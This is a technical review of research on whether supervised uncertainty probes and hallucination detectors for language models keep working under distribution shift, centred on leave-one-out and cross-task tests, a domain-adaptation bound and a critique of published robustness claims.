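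Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance without any grades by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimate. For probes, this is unlikely to separate near shifts from far ones, because a linear classifier with 4,096 input features could probably tell any two of the datasets apart, making every shift look about as large as possible. The allowance for sampling error is an even bigger problem, because the paper's formula puts it at about 24 for a linear probe and 1,800 answers from each side, while the error rate it applies to cannot exceed 1.

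The bound still helps diagnose why a probe fails to transfer. If λ is large, no probe of this design works on both kinds of data, and better training on one kind cannot help. If λ is small but the distance is large, a probe that works on both exists, but training on one kind may fail to find it. Estimating λ requires graded test data. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, but for probes, the main question is whether it is negligible.

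### What the projections show

Probes trained on the test dataset itself work, so the signal exists there. Stacey and colleagues traced the loss on PubMedQA with a linear model that first compresses Llama's middle-layer hidden states to two dimensions. It uses partial least squares, which looks for the directions most useful for predicting the grades. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the real AlignScores, on the training data and then on the test data.

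| Test dataset | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.74, then 0.52 | 0.54, then 0.46 | 0.55, then 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.60, then 0.54 | 0.57, then 0.26 | 0.55, then 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.38, then 0.35 | 0.62, then −0.07 | 0.55, then −0.09 |

Poor learning of the training data can't explain the failures on PubMedQA. The leave-one-out projection fitted its training pool better (0.62) than the in-distribution projection fitted PubMedQA (0.38), yet it had no predictive power on the test answers. The cause must therefore be the distance term or λ in the bound.

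On SciQ, the loss is moderate in the leave-one-out test and larger in the cross-task test, as expected. The TriviaQA correlations do not follow this order and are nearly equal, at 0.26 in the leave-one-out test and 0.27 in the cross-task test, even though Stacey and colleagues describe the separation between good and bad answers as weakening under leave-one-out training and largely collapsing under cross-task training. SAPLMA, which is not limited to two dimensions, did score higher in the leave-one-out test on TriviaQA (0.48, against 0.36 in the cross-task test).

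None of these results distinguish a large distance from a large λ. ProbeDrift doesn't include the control needed to do so, a single probe trained on both tasks together, including data from the test dataset. One could train a probe on 900 PubMedQA answers and 900 summaries and test it on both tasks. If it did about as well on each task as a probe trained only on that task, λ would be small.

### Training one probe on everything

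Research on whether language models represent truth has come closer to running this control. But much of it uses true and false sentences that the model reads, not answers it writes, so the results apply to uncertainty methods only by analogy.

Negation is the simplest case. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" can fail on "The city of Paris is not in Australia". *Truth is Universal* (2024) traces the failure to two directions in the hidden states. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, which is sensitive to polarity, they switch sides when the sentence is negated. If a probe puts weight a on the general direction and b on the other, the gap between its scores for true and false sentences is proportional to

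- a + b on affirmative sentences
- a − b on negated sentences

Affirmative sentences alone cannot show which of the two weights produces the gap. A probe with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 separates affirmative sentences well, with a gap of 1.0, but its gap on negated sentences is −0.4, so it ranks those backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence penalises b. Here λ was small, but training on affirmative sentences failed to find the probe that achieves it.

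How far this holds depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on those sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated ones, an almost complete reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe transferred to negated sentences. ProbeDrift's early layers also did badly after a shift. Surface features of this kind are one plausible reason, but nobody has tested that on graded answers.

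Poulis and colleagues also found that truth becomes readable in early layers for simple facts, but in much later layers for arithmetic or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany. No single layer was best for every task. λ may therefore be larger for a probe that reads a single layer than for the whole model.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the joint-training control in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built sets of true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two sets about lying. In one lying set, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. On Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than any in ProbeDrift, linear probes transferred well among the five types of truth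 but scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the set that asks for dishonest statements scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below the chance level of 0.5.

A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, and that transfer between two domains is poor when training fails to find it. The result shows that λ was small in their setting.

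But a small λ does not require the domains to have anything in common, even for a linear probe, which cannot switch between separate rules. Suppose truth shows up along direction u for trivia and along an unrelated direction v for summaries. A probe that adds the two,

score = h·u + h·v

ranks trivia well if trivia answers vary little along v, and summaries well if they vary little along u. It works on both tasks and would still be no help on a third, where truth lies along some other direction. In thousands of dimensions there is room for many such directions.

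*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares linear probes trained on graded answers from one task, from all tasks except the target, and from all tasks together. The specialised probes did best, but those trained on all tasks were only slightly worse. The paper takes the remaining gap as support for its claim that each task has its own direction. A probe restricted to combinations of the directions learned on the other tasks also did worse than a specialised one. The joint probe may do nearly as well despite the near-orthogonal directions because it adds up separate signals, though this is an inference. If so, adding the target task to the training data would fix the problem for that task but would help little with a truly new one.

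The angle between two probes does not reliably predict transfer either. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed a direction for correctness on each of three benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA) in five models. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles, and no pair exceeded 0.31. Yet the ARC direction improved answer selection on TruthfulQA by 12.9 percentage points for Gemma, 8.6 for Llama and 4.8 for Qwen, compared with choosing by log-probability. In some other cases it made selection worse.

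Ying and colleagues offer an explanation for how directions that look unrelated can transfer. Their hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100, so differences in all the others lower the cosine without affecting any prediction. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the weights of the two probes. This version explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of the two was trained on the test domain, where such probes were nearly perfect. A probe that agrees with a nearly perfect probe will itself do well. It also can't be used to predict transfer in advance, since it requires a probe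 trained on the target.

### Where the far test was easier

The bound refers to distances and joint errors, and neither has to follow the task labels that ProbeDrift uses to order its settings. In fact the scores often break that order. These are SAPLMA's PRRs on the four question-answering datasets, with Llama's middle layer:

| Test dataset | Leave-one-out | MedQUAD only (same task) | Three summarisation datasets | SamSum only (other task) |
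|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| CoQA | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

SAPLMA averages 0.26 on the three short-answer datasets when trained on MedQUAD and 0.35 when trained on three summarisation datasets, although MedQUAD shares the test task. Other methods show the same effect. Across eleven methods and two language models, the cross-task mixture beat the single same-task dataset in 12 of 22 comparisons of the short-answer averages, so the test intended to be harder was actually harder slightly less than half the time.

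Variety in the training data could explain part of the gap, since one setting trains on three datasets and the other on one. Ben-David and colleagues offer some theoretical support by extending their bound to several sources, where it becomes tighter if a mixture of sources resembles the target more than any single source does. But training on SamSum, also a single dataset, averaged 0.32, compared with 0.35 for the mixture. Variety can account for that difference, which leaves about two thirds of the gap unexplained. With Gemma, the averages were 0.11 for MedQUAD, 0.21 for SamSum and 0.30 for the mixture, so variety could explain about half of the gap.

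Most of the reversal on Llama comes from CoQA. Without it, MedQUAD and the summaries score almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.36. CoQA's answers come from a passage in the prompt, as summaries do, while TriviaQA requires the model to recall facts, as MedQUAD largely does. MedQUAD's best score was on TriviaQA and its worst was on CoQA. This suggests that the source of the answer, the prompt or the model's recall, may matter more than whether the task is called question answering. Stacey and colleagues did not test this, and the SciQ results fit it poorly. Summaries did better than MedQUAD on SciQ, and their lead grew from 0.08 to 0.39 when a judging model graded the test answers.

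MedQUAD also differs from the short-answer datasets in that it is medical and has long answers. Length alone can't explain why it did worse than summaries, which are also long. Transfer can also fail without a difference in length. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on three multiple-choice datasets, where every answer was a single letter. With Llama 2, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78 when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on. It was 0.66 to 0.67 when they were trained on MMLU and tested on RACE, a test of reading comprehension, or the reverse, but only 0.52 to 0.55 between either of those datasets and SWAG, a test of common sense.

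PubMedQA is the clearest case where the far test gives a higher score than the near one, with 0.19 in the cross-task test and 0.04 in the leave-one-out test. Answer length is a plausible explanation. Of the 1,800 examples in PubMedQA's leave-one-out pool, 800 come from SciQ, TriviaQA, CoQA and MMLU, which all require very short answers. The cross-task mixture includes none of these datasets, and its news summaries are closer in length to PubMedQA's answers.

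The MedQUAD column is evidence against giving this explanation much weight. MedQUAD shares PubMedQA's task, medical domain and long answers, yet a probe trained on it scored only 0.06. Perhaps similarity in length helps only when the training data is also varied, which would be consistent with the difference between training on SamSum alone (0.08) and on all three summarisation datasets (0.19). With so few settings, several such explanations could fit the results.

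Chance may also account for much of the PubMedQA reversal. If its scores varied between random seeds as much as SciQ's did, a difference of 0.15 would be only about 1.2 standard deviations. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the leave-one-out score was −0.09 and the cross-task score about 0, so both must have been around −0.2 on Gemma. On Llama, the order reverses under a different grader. The cross-task score was higher than the leave-one-out score on all three long-answer datasets with Llama, but its average over those datasets was lower with Gemma. It is safer to conclude that the order of two scores near zero means little.

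### Attempted remedies

The bound suggests that more training examples from the same sources help a probe fit those sources, but change neither the distance to the test data nor λ. This matches the small, inconsistent gains that Stacey and colleagues got from two and four times as many examples. With last-layer hidden states, the leave-one-out score fell from 0.17 to 0.06, then rose to 0.22.

Adding new sources could help more because it can change the distance between the training and test data. According to Poulis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets helped. Adding just a second dataset added little in nine comparisons by Ha and Vo, where a probe trained on two datasets never had an AUROC more than 0.02 above that of the better single-dataset probe. It did protect against picking the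 wrong source. On RACE, with Llama 2, a probe trained on SWAG scored 0.52, one trained on MMLU 0.67, and one trained on both 0.68.

Ha and Vo proposed giving the probe some features that do not depend on the dataset. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly. For short answers, they computed the negative log-probability and entropy at each token and used the average and maximum of each. They gave these four or five numbers, along with the 4,096 in the hidden state, to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

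The extra features helped in most cases and hurt in some. Ha and Vo checked which inputs the forest relied on and found that it gave the extra features too little weight in some of the failures. They tried keeping only the 300 hidden-state numbers most correlated with correctness, to reduce competition with the extra features, but this did not help consistently either. This is probably because both the forest and the selection of the 300 favour inputs that predict grades on the training dataset, whether or not they do so on other datasets.

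*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) goes further and argues for relying on the model's confidence instead of its hidden states. It studies predictors that estimate, before the model answers, whether it will be right. Such a predictor can use information about the model, such as whether it knows the fact, or about the question alone. For instance, the predictor may recognise subjects the model is weak in. If a dataset mixes yes-or-no questions with open ones, it can also learn that the model gets at least half of the yes-or-no questions right by luck. These shortcuts stop working when the new data has a different mixture of subjects or formats.

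A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has ample room to encode the subject and the question type, which a predictor can learn to use as shortcuts. A predictor that receives only a single confidence score has little opportunity to do this, because the score has almost no room for that information. Seo and colleagues report that methods based on information about the model are more robust. They propose having the model answer in one word so that its confidence is concentrated in one probability, but acknowledge that this has limits for long answers.

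Their method for measuring shortcuts makes the strong assumption that the information in the question doesn't overlap with the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone, subtract that from its actual performance, and attribute the rest to awareness. If the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.70 and the full predictor reached 0.80, they would attribute 0.10 to awareness. But the two kinds of information can overlap, because a model that is weak in history will often also be unsure about history. The subtraction then attributes too little to awareness.

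In ProbeDrift, MSP, which is a single number, fits the argument on short answers but fails on long ones, so having few inputs is not enough to make a method robust. MSP's robustness on short answers may come more from its fixed rule, which training data cannot distort, than from its being a single number.

Hybrid Back-Off, the combination of SAPLMA and MSP by Stacey and colleagues, accepts that the probe will fail far from its training data and tries to limit the damage. It ranks the Mahalanobis distance of each test answer among the distances of the training answers, and divides by their number plus one to get a value R between 0 and 1. The weight on MSP is then

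- R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5
- 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the remainder. An answer at the centre of the training data gets an even mixture of both, while an answer farther out than about half the training data is ranked by MSP alone. In the cross-task test on short answers, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.57 with Llama and 0.64 with Gemma, exactly the same as MSP. It avoided the loss by hardly using the probe. On long answers it scored 0.03 and −0.08.

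## Why have published studies reached opposite conclusions about transfer?

Between 2024 and 2026, some researchers reported that learned uncertainty estimates transfer well to new data, while others found that they barely transfer. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on supervised methods. Three contain no test under distribution shift. For the other 13, Stacey and colleagues recorded the kinds of shift, the type of test data and the baselines. They counted a paper as making a positive claim if its method did better on average under shift than every baseline in the paper.

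One might expect the papers with positive claims to have used easier tests, but the two groups look almost the same:

| What the paper includes | 7 papers with a positive claim | 6 papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out test | 3 | 3 |
| Training on one same-task dataset | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-task test | 4 | 4 |
| Test data that is not all synthetic | 5 | 5 |
| Strong unsupervised baseline | 3 | 4 |
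| Strong supervised baseline | 3 | 2 |
| Both strong baselines | 0 | 1 |

A strong unsupervised baseline here is one that uses the model's token probabilities, such as MSP. A strong supervised baseline is a probe on hidden states from any layer except the first and last.

Only three of the 13 papers used both a leave-one-out test and a cross-task test, and of those three, only the paper by Kapoor and colleagues makes a positive claim. Across the survey, eight papers ran a cross-task test and six ran a leave-one-out test. These counts don't fit Stacey and colleagues' claim that earlier evaluation tends to favour near shifts, though the claim may be fair for the methods they retested.

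Stacey and colleagues also report that 54% of the papers tested only one kind of shift. In their table, six of the 13 papers did, which is 46%. The seven papers that tested two kinds make up 54%, so Stacey and colleagues probably swapped the two figures. Their percentages for missing baselines match the table.

Whether a paper counts as positive depends partly on which methods it compares against. Kossen and colleagues (2024) call their probes "robust and cheap" in their title, and the subtitle of *Truth is Universal* is "Robust Detection of Lies in LLMs", but neither paper counts as positive. Only Kossen and colleagues included both strong baselines, which made a positive claim harder to support. A paper can also count as positive when its method loses most of its accuracy after a shift, as long as the competing methods do worse.

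No two of the surveyed papers used the same combination of test datasets, so the counts can't explain why the results differ. Explaining that requires looking at what individual studies did.

### Transfer between related datasets

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports the clearest recent success. It trains a classifier on existing uncertainty scores rather than hidden states, using 17 scores for short answers. Some are computed from token probabilities, some measure agreement among ten sampled answers, and two come from asking a model to assess the answer. The classifier is called an ensemble because it combines several scores into one.

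The ensemble was tested on four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Each transfer used two datasets from the same domain, such as two sets of mathematics problems or two sets of factual questions, with the ensemble trained on one and tested on the other. In 28 transfers, the ensemble beat the best single score 23 times, tied twice and lost three times, by 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. Compared with an ensemble trained on the test dataset itself, it did no worse in 13 of the 28 transfers and was never more than 0.03 AUROC worse.

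Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using the test results, which no user could do, and this made it harder for the ensemble to beat. But the ensemble had a similar advantage, because they also reported the best of four ways of combining the scores for each setting.

Chauhan and colleagues tested only small shifts. Their two long-answer datasets, on rivers and edible mushrooms, even share a question template. They acknowledge that they did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and that the loss there may be much larger. Their test corresponds to training on one same-task dataset in ProbeDrift. But ProbeDrift's same-task dataset for trivia is MedQUAD, which has long medical answers, and that is surely a larger change than moving from one set of mathematics problems to another.

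The inputs probably also helped, because each of the 17 scores is meant to measure confidence even without training. If most of them rank answers reasonably well on the new dataset, a weighted average with slightly wrong weights usually will too. The same isn't true of a probe that combines 4,096 numbers from a hidden state, because most of those numbers mean nothing on their own.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, do use hidden states, but reduce them to three numbers. They study questions whose answers lie in a supplied text, and compare the model with a hypothetical version of itself that has a perfect prompt. They prove that

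KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖

P and P* are the actual and ideal models' probabilities for the next token, and h and h* are their last-layer hidden states. W is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P*. A model whose hidden state is close to the ideal one therefore can't have probabilities very different from the ideal model's.

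Nobody can compute h*, so Bakman and colleagues guess that three features account for most of the gap: reliance on the supplied text, comprehension of it, and honesty. To find the honesty feature, they run the same answers through the model twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to be a liar, and take the main direction in which the hidden states differ. They then use 256 graded answers to choose a layer for each feature and fit three weights. The inequality supports measuring a gap, but not the choice of these three features.

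With Llama-3.1-8B, this method had in-distribution PRRs of 0.65 on questions about scientific papers, 0.67 on Wikipedia passages and 0.60 on stories, compared with 0.60, 0.53 and 0.47 for SAPLMA. Bakman and colleagues then trained both methods on one dataset and tested them on another, and report that theirs was more robust. This is plausible, since the three directions are determined by contrasting prompts rather than grades, which leaves little for the training data to distort. But SAPLMA had only 256 training examples, about a seventh of what it gets in ProbeDrift.

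*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) computes one number per layer. A token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next partly because attention brings in information from other tokens, and partly because a feed-forward network adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. The number measures how closely the direction of this change agrees with the attention weights. Close agreement suggests that attention caused most of the change, and poor agreement suggests that the feed-forward network did. A small classifier, with fewer than 16,000 parameters for most models, then predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right.

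On four question-answering datasets and three models, the method's in-distribution AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84, and it beat SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 combinations. Zhang and colleagues report that it had the smallest average drop of three trained methods when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. They also found that the average number at each layer followed nearly the same curve on all four datasets, and took this to reflect the model rather than the data. This is evidence that the distribution of the inputs, P(h), changes little between these datasets, but it doesn't show that the inputs' relation to correctness, P(c | h), stays the same.

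Neither Bakman and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an unsupervised method in their transfer tests, although their in-distribution results suggest that one could have won some comparisons. On the questions about stories, the unsupervised method SAR tied with Bakman and colleagues' method at 0.60 with Llama. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2, perplexity, which averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.80 for the ICR probe. A small loss from the shift would put either trained method behind.

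SATMD also has few inputs, ten numbers per answer, yet in ProbeDrift it scored −0.15 on Llama's short answers after training on one dataset from the same task.

### Claims, entities and whole answers

Shelmanov and colleagues also reported strong generalisation for Uhead, which they trained on biographies and tested on synthetic texts from other domains. The survey classifies this as training on one same-task dataset. In that setting, ProbeDrift reports much less favourable results, with PRRs of 0.24 and 0.15 for the two versions of Uhead on short answers from Llama.

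Stacey and colleagues' test may be unfair to Uhead, because they scored whole answers with a tool designed to check single claims. They did this to compare Uhead directly with other methods and to avoid needing claim-level training data.

Scoring whole answers instead of separate claims probably matters little for in-distribution results on short answers. A SciQ answer of one or two words is roughly a single claim, and Uhead matched SAPLMA at 0.63 when its training data came from the test dataset. The change could matter more for transfer. In the cross-task test, Uhead trained on whole summaries, each with a single grade, and then scored answers of about two words. Training on the separate claims in those summaries would have given it more examples, closer in length to the test answers. Stacey and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their result is evidence against using Uhead on whole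 answers, not against the original finding.

The long-answer results of Chauhan and colleagues offer some indirect support for working with individual claims. They scored each claim separately, with about 32 per answer, and AUROC fell by at most 0.03 in transfer. However, their test was easier because the questions shared a template.

Obeso and colleagues, whose probes are designed to detect false entities in long texts, have a similar defence. According to the survey, they tested the probes within and across tasks, on data that was not all synthetic and against a strong unsupervised baseline, which makes theirs one of the better-tested positive claims. When Stacey and colleagues retested the probes, they treated each whole answer as a single entity. This method suits a 54-word news summary poorly, which may help explain why the probes scored near zero on long answers.

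On short answers, the retested probes scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.37 on TriviaQA and 0.26 on CoQA. SciQ was not in their training data, and their score there was higher than middle-layer SAPLMA's in every shifted setting except leave-one-out. On TriviaQA, the probes scored lower than SAPLMA did in the leave-one-out test (0.48) and half as high as SAPLMA did in-distribution (0.74). Unfamiliar questions can't explain this, because TriviaQA was part of the probes' training data. The cause is more likely to be the way the retest used the probes, or the difference between entity labels and AlignScore grades, so the retest is weak evidence against the original claim.

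### Failures after small changes

The distance of the shift alone does not explain the disagreement, because a method can fail after a very small shift. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested SAPLMA on negated sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes neither its subject nor the task, yet SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance, according to Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*.

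Like the probes in *Truth is Universal*, this probe may have learned a mixture of truth and the absence of negation. Its failure is weaker evidence about how a probe would do on another question-answering dataset, where right and wrong answers rarely differ by a "not".

Dubanowska and colleagues ran tests on RAGTruth, whose three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data, and showed that a good score on the whole collection can be misleading. Human annotators found unsupported content in 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 that earlier researchers had reported for SAPLMA. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested SAPLMA themselves, it scored 0.75 on the three tasks together,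 but only 0.55 to 0.60 on each one separately.

They then trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55. They also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, and the results were again near 0.5. They concluded that none of the methods did better than chance on unfamiliar data.

The cross-task figures for SAPLMA provide almost no evidence about transfer. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 when the training and test tasks were the same, which is already close to chance, and 0.55 when they differed. The researchers had also chosen its settings for the three tasks together, where a method can score well just by recognising the business descriptions. Those settings may have been poor for detecting errors within a task.

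Other near-chance results may come from how Dubanowska and colleagues calculated AUROC. One of their detectors uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a large set of mostly inactive features. In all six cross-task tests, it flagged every answer or all but one, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5000 in five of them. That is what one gets by calculating AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores:

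AUROC = (share of bad answers flagged + share of good answers not flagged) / 2

If a detector flags every answer, the share of bad answers it flags is 1 and the share of good answers it leaves unflagged is 0. The average is 0.5, however well the underlying scores rank the answers. The detector's other results fit this formula too. Logistic regression was probably scored the same way, since its AUROC equals its average recall to four decimal places on two of the three tasks. The share of bad answers varies so much between RAGTruth's tasks that a cut-off learned on one could easily fail on another, even if the ranking were still useful.

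### How much the distance explains

In ProbeDrift's results for short answers from Llama, the eleven supervised methods have an average PRR of 0.29 in the leave-one-out test and 0.12 in the cross-task test, a difference of 0.17. The standard deviation among the methods is 0.17 in the first test and 0.20 in the second, so by this rough comparison the choice of method matters about as much as the distance of the shift. Two research groups could run the same test and disagree because they picked different methods.

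Two studies trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on new questions, with different results. The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues did well on the question-answering part of HaluEval, while those of Dubanowska and colleagues stayed near 0.5 on SQuAD. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on answers from six models and used a separate model to read each answer. Dubanowska and colleagues used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, and their linear probes used only the last token. In ProbeDrift, the last token transfers to a new task less well than an average over the answer. The test sets also differ, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

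Baselines can change the conclusion even when the score stays the same. After training on one same-task dataset, the one-layer version of Uhead scored 0.24 on short answers from Llama. On the same answers:

- Last-layer SAPLMA scored −0.12, so Uhead would appear to be a large improvement.
- Middle-layer SAPLMA scored 0.26, so Uhead would appear to be no improvement.
- MSP scored 0.57, so Uhead would appear to be a failure.

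Stacey and colleagues name Shelmanov and colleagues among those who used last-layer hidden states as a baseline.

Even a strong unsupervised baseline is much easier to beat on long answers than on short ones. In the cross-task test with Llama, middle-layer SAPLMA had a PRR of 0.35 on short answers and lost to MSP, but it beat MSP on long answers with a PRR of only 0.12. The long-answer result would therefore support a positive claim, even though its PRR was lower. Answer length may partly explain why Shelmanov and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues, who worked on long texts, reported beating their baselines, while Orgad and colleagues, whose baseline was strong on tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, mostly did not.

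Synthetic data explains less of the disagreement. Stacey and colleagues say that positive claims often rest on synthetic tests, but in their table only two of the seven papers with positive claims rely on such tests, as does one of the other six papers. Synthetic texts may make transfer easier when they share a format with the training data, which could have helped Uhead. They can also make a test harder, because a researcher can change one feature, such as negation, and keep everything else the same.

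The correctness function may matter more than any of these on long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on grades from AlignScore and on grades from a judging model, using the same language model. These are the PRRs on PubMedQA:

| Grades used for training | Grades used for testing | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
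| Judging model | Judging model | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Judging model | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

A researcher who used AlignScore throughout would conclude that the probe transfers poorly, while one who used the judging model throughout would conclude that it transfers fairly well. Bakman and colleagues and Chauhan and colleagues both relied mainly on a judging model, which may partly explain why they found more transfer than ProbeDrift's main results show. Whether the judging model grades long answers better than AlignScore is uncertain. In the small human check on XSum, the judging model's agreement with the human was 0.52 and AlignScore's was 0.32, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

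The last row of the table shows that changing the grader between training and testing can reduce a probe's performance to chance, even when the questions come from the same dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues also changed graders when they moved from RAGTruth, where human annotators supplied the labels, to SQuAD, where Llama 3 70B judged the answers. Some of the failure they attribute to unfamiliar data may therefore come from the new grader.

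## Why does a claim of robustness need both tests?

Calling an uncertainty method robust is a prediction about how it will do on untested data. A good leave-one-out score supports that prediction for datasets related to the training pool, and a good cross-task score supports it for a task the pool doesn't cover. Neither result implies the other. A probe can do well in the leave-one-out test by using cues that related datasets share but a different task lacks. It can also learn something misleading from a mixed pool that it would not have learned from the other task alone, in which case its cross-task score will be higher.

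A claim of robustness concerns how well a method performs, so both tests are needed even when they rank the methods similarly. Among the eleven methods that Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.79 with Llama, though only 0.56 with Gemma. If every method had scored exactly 0.5 lower in the cross-task test than in the leave-one-out test, the correlation would have been perfect, but with Llama ten of the eleven would have done worse than chance in the cross-task test.

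Success on one unfamiliar dataset can also be a poor guide to success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained language models on one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training. A model that has learned its own dataset better tends to do better everywhere, so they first removed that effect. For each test dataset and each point in training, they computed

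e = actual score − score predicted from performance on the training dataset

and then correlated the values of e for pairs of test datasets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another.

After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models in Boglioni and colleagues' study scored 86% and 84% on MNLI, a similar dataset. On PAWS, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 50% and 70%. Anyone who had tested only on MNLI would have thought the two models about equally robust. The study tested whole language models, not probes, but it found this disagreement between datasets even though the task stayed the same.

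### What counts as a pass

A PRR above 0 on the new data shows that something the method learned has carried over. If the method also beats MSP, which needs no training, then the training was worth doing. If a new method beats middle-layer SAPLMA as well, there is some evidence that it improves on existing probes.

A method should have to beat random ranking, MSP and existing probes such as SAPLMA, because beating only one of them can be misleading. With Gemma, MSP averaged −0.10 on long answers, so a method could beat it there by ranking answers at random. On short answers with Llama, a new probe could beat SAPLMA in the cross-task test, 0.40 to 0.35, and still score far below MSP's 0.57.

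The margin matters too, because a probe's score depends partly on the random seed used in training. Over five seeds and three datasets, the standard deviation of SAPLMA's average score was 0.03 in the leave-one-out test and 0.05 in the cross-task test. Its cross-task score was 0.30 with the single seed used for the main results, but averaged 0.22 over all five. The last-layer version varied more. On SciQ, its cross-task score was −0.33 with the original seed, but averaged −0.02 over all five.

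If other methods vary about as much, a method trained once should beat MSP by two standard deviations to pass, which is roughly 0.06 in the leave-one-out test and 0.10 in the cross-task test. Only one of the eleven methods, HUQ-SATMD, beat MSP on short answers under any shift, and its margin was 0.02.

The baselines also need the same grader as the method. When the judging model supplied the grades for both training and testing, SAPLMA scored 0.72 in the leave-one-out test and 0.55 in the cross-task test, averaged over SciQ and TriviaQA. Stacey and colleagues give no MSP score under that grader, so readers can't tell whether SAPLMA passed, although its scores look strong.

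### The four possible outcomes

Passing both tests supports a claim that a method is robust to new datasets and to the particular change of task tested. None of the eleven methods passed both on short answers. The tests also leave out some shifts, such as a change in the language model that writes the answers. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose AUC fell only from 0.84 in-distribution to 0.81 on answers from language models absent from its training data. When the detector was transferred between two datasets, its AUC was 0.74 in one direction and 0.63 in the other. Passing both tests also can't rule out that the probe learned the grader's biases, since the same correctness function grades every dataset in both tests.

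A method that passes the leave-one-out test but fails the cross-task test is suitable for tasks that its training pool covers. HUQ-SATMD with Llama comes closest to this. Even the leave-one-out pass is somewhat suspect, because related datasets can share the same flaws. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question-answering datasets for shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to go with the right answer. It found the same types of shortcut in the datasets used to train models and the supposedly unfamiliar ones used to test them, so a model can rely on a shortcut and still do well on the test. The study concerned models that answer questions, but a probe could also pass a leave-one-out test by relying on a shared shortcut.

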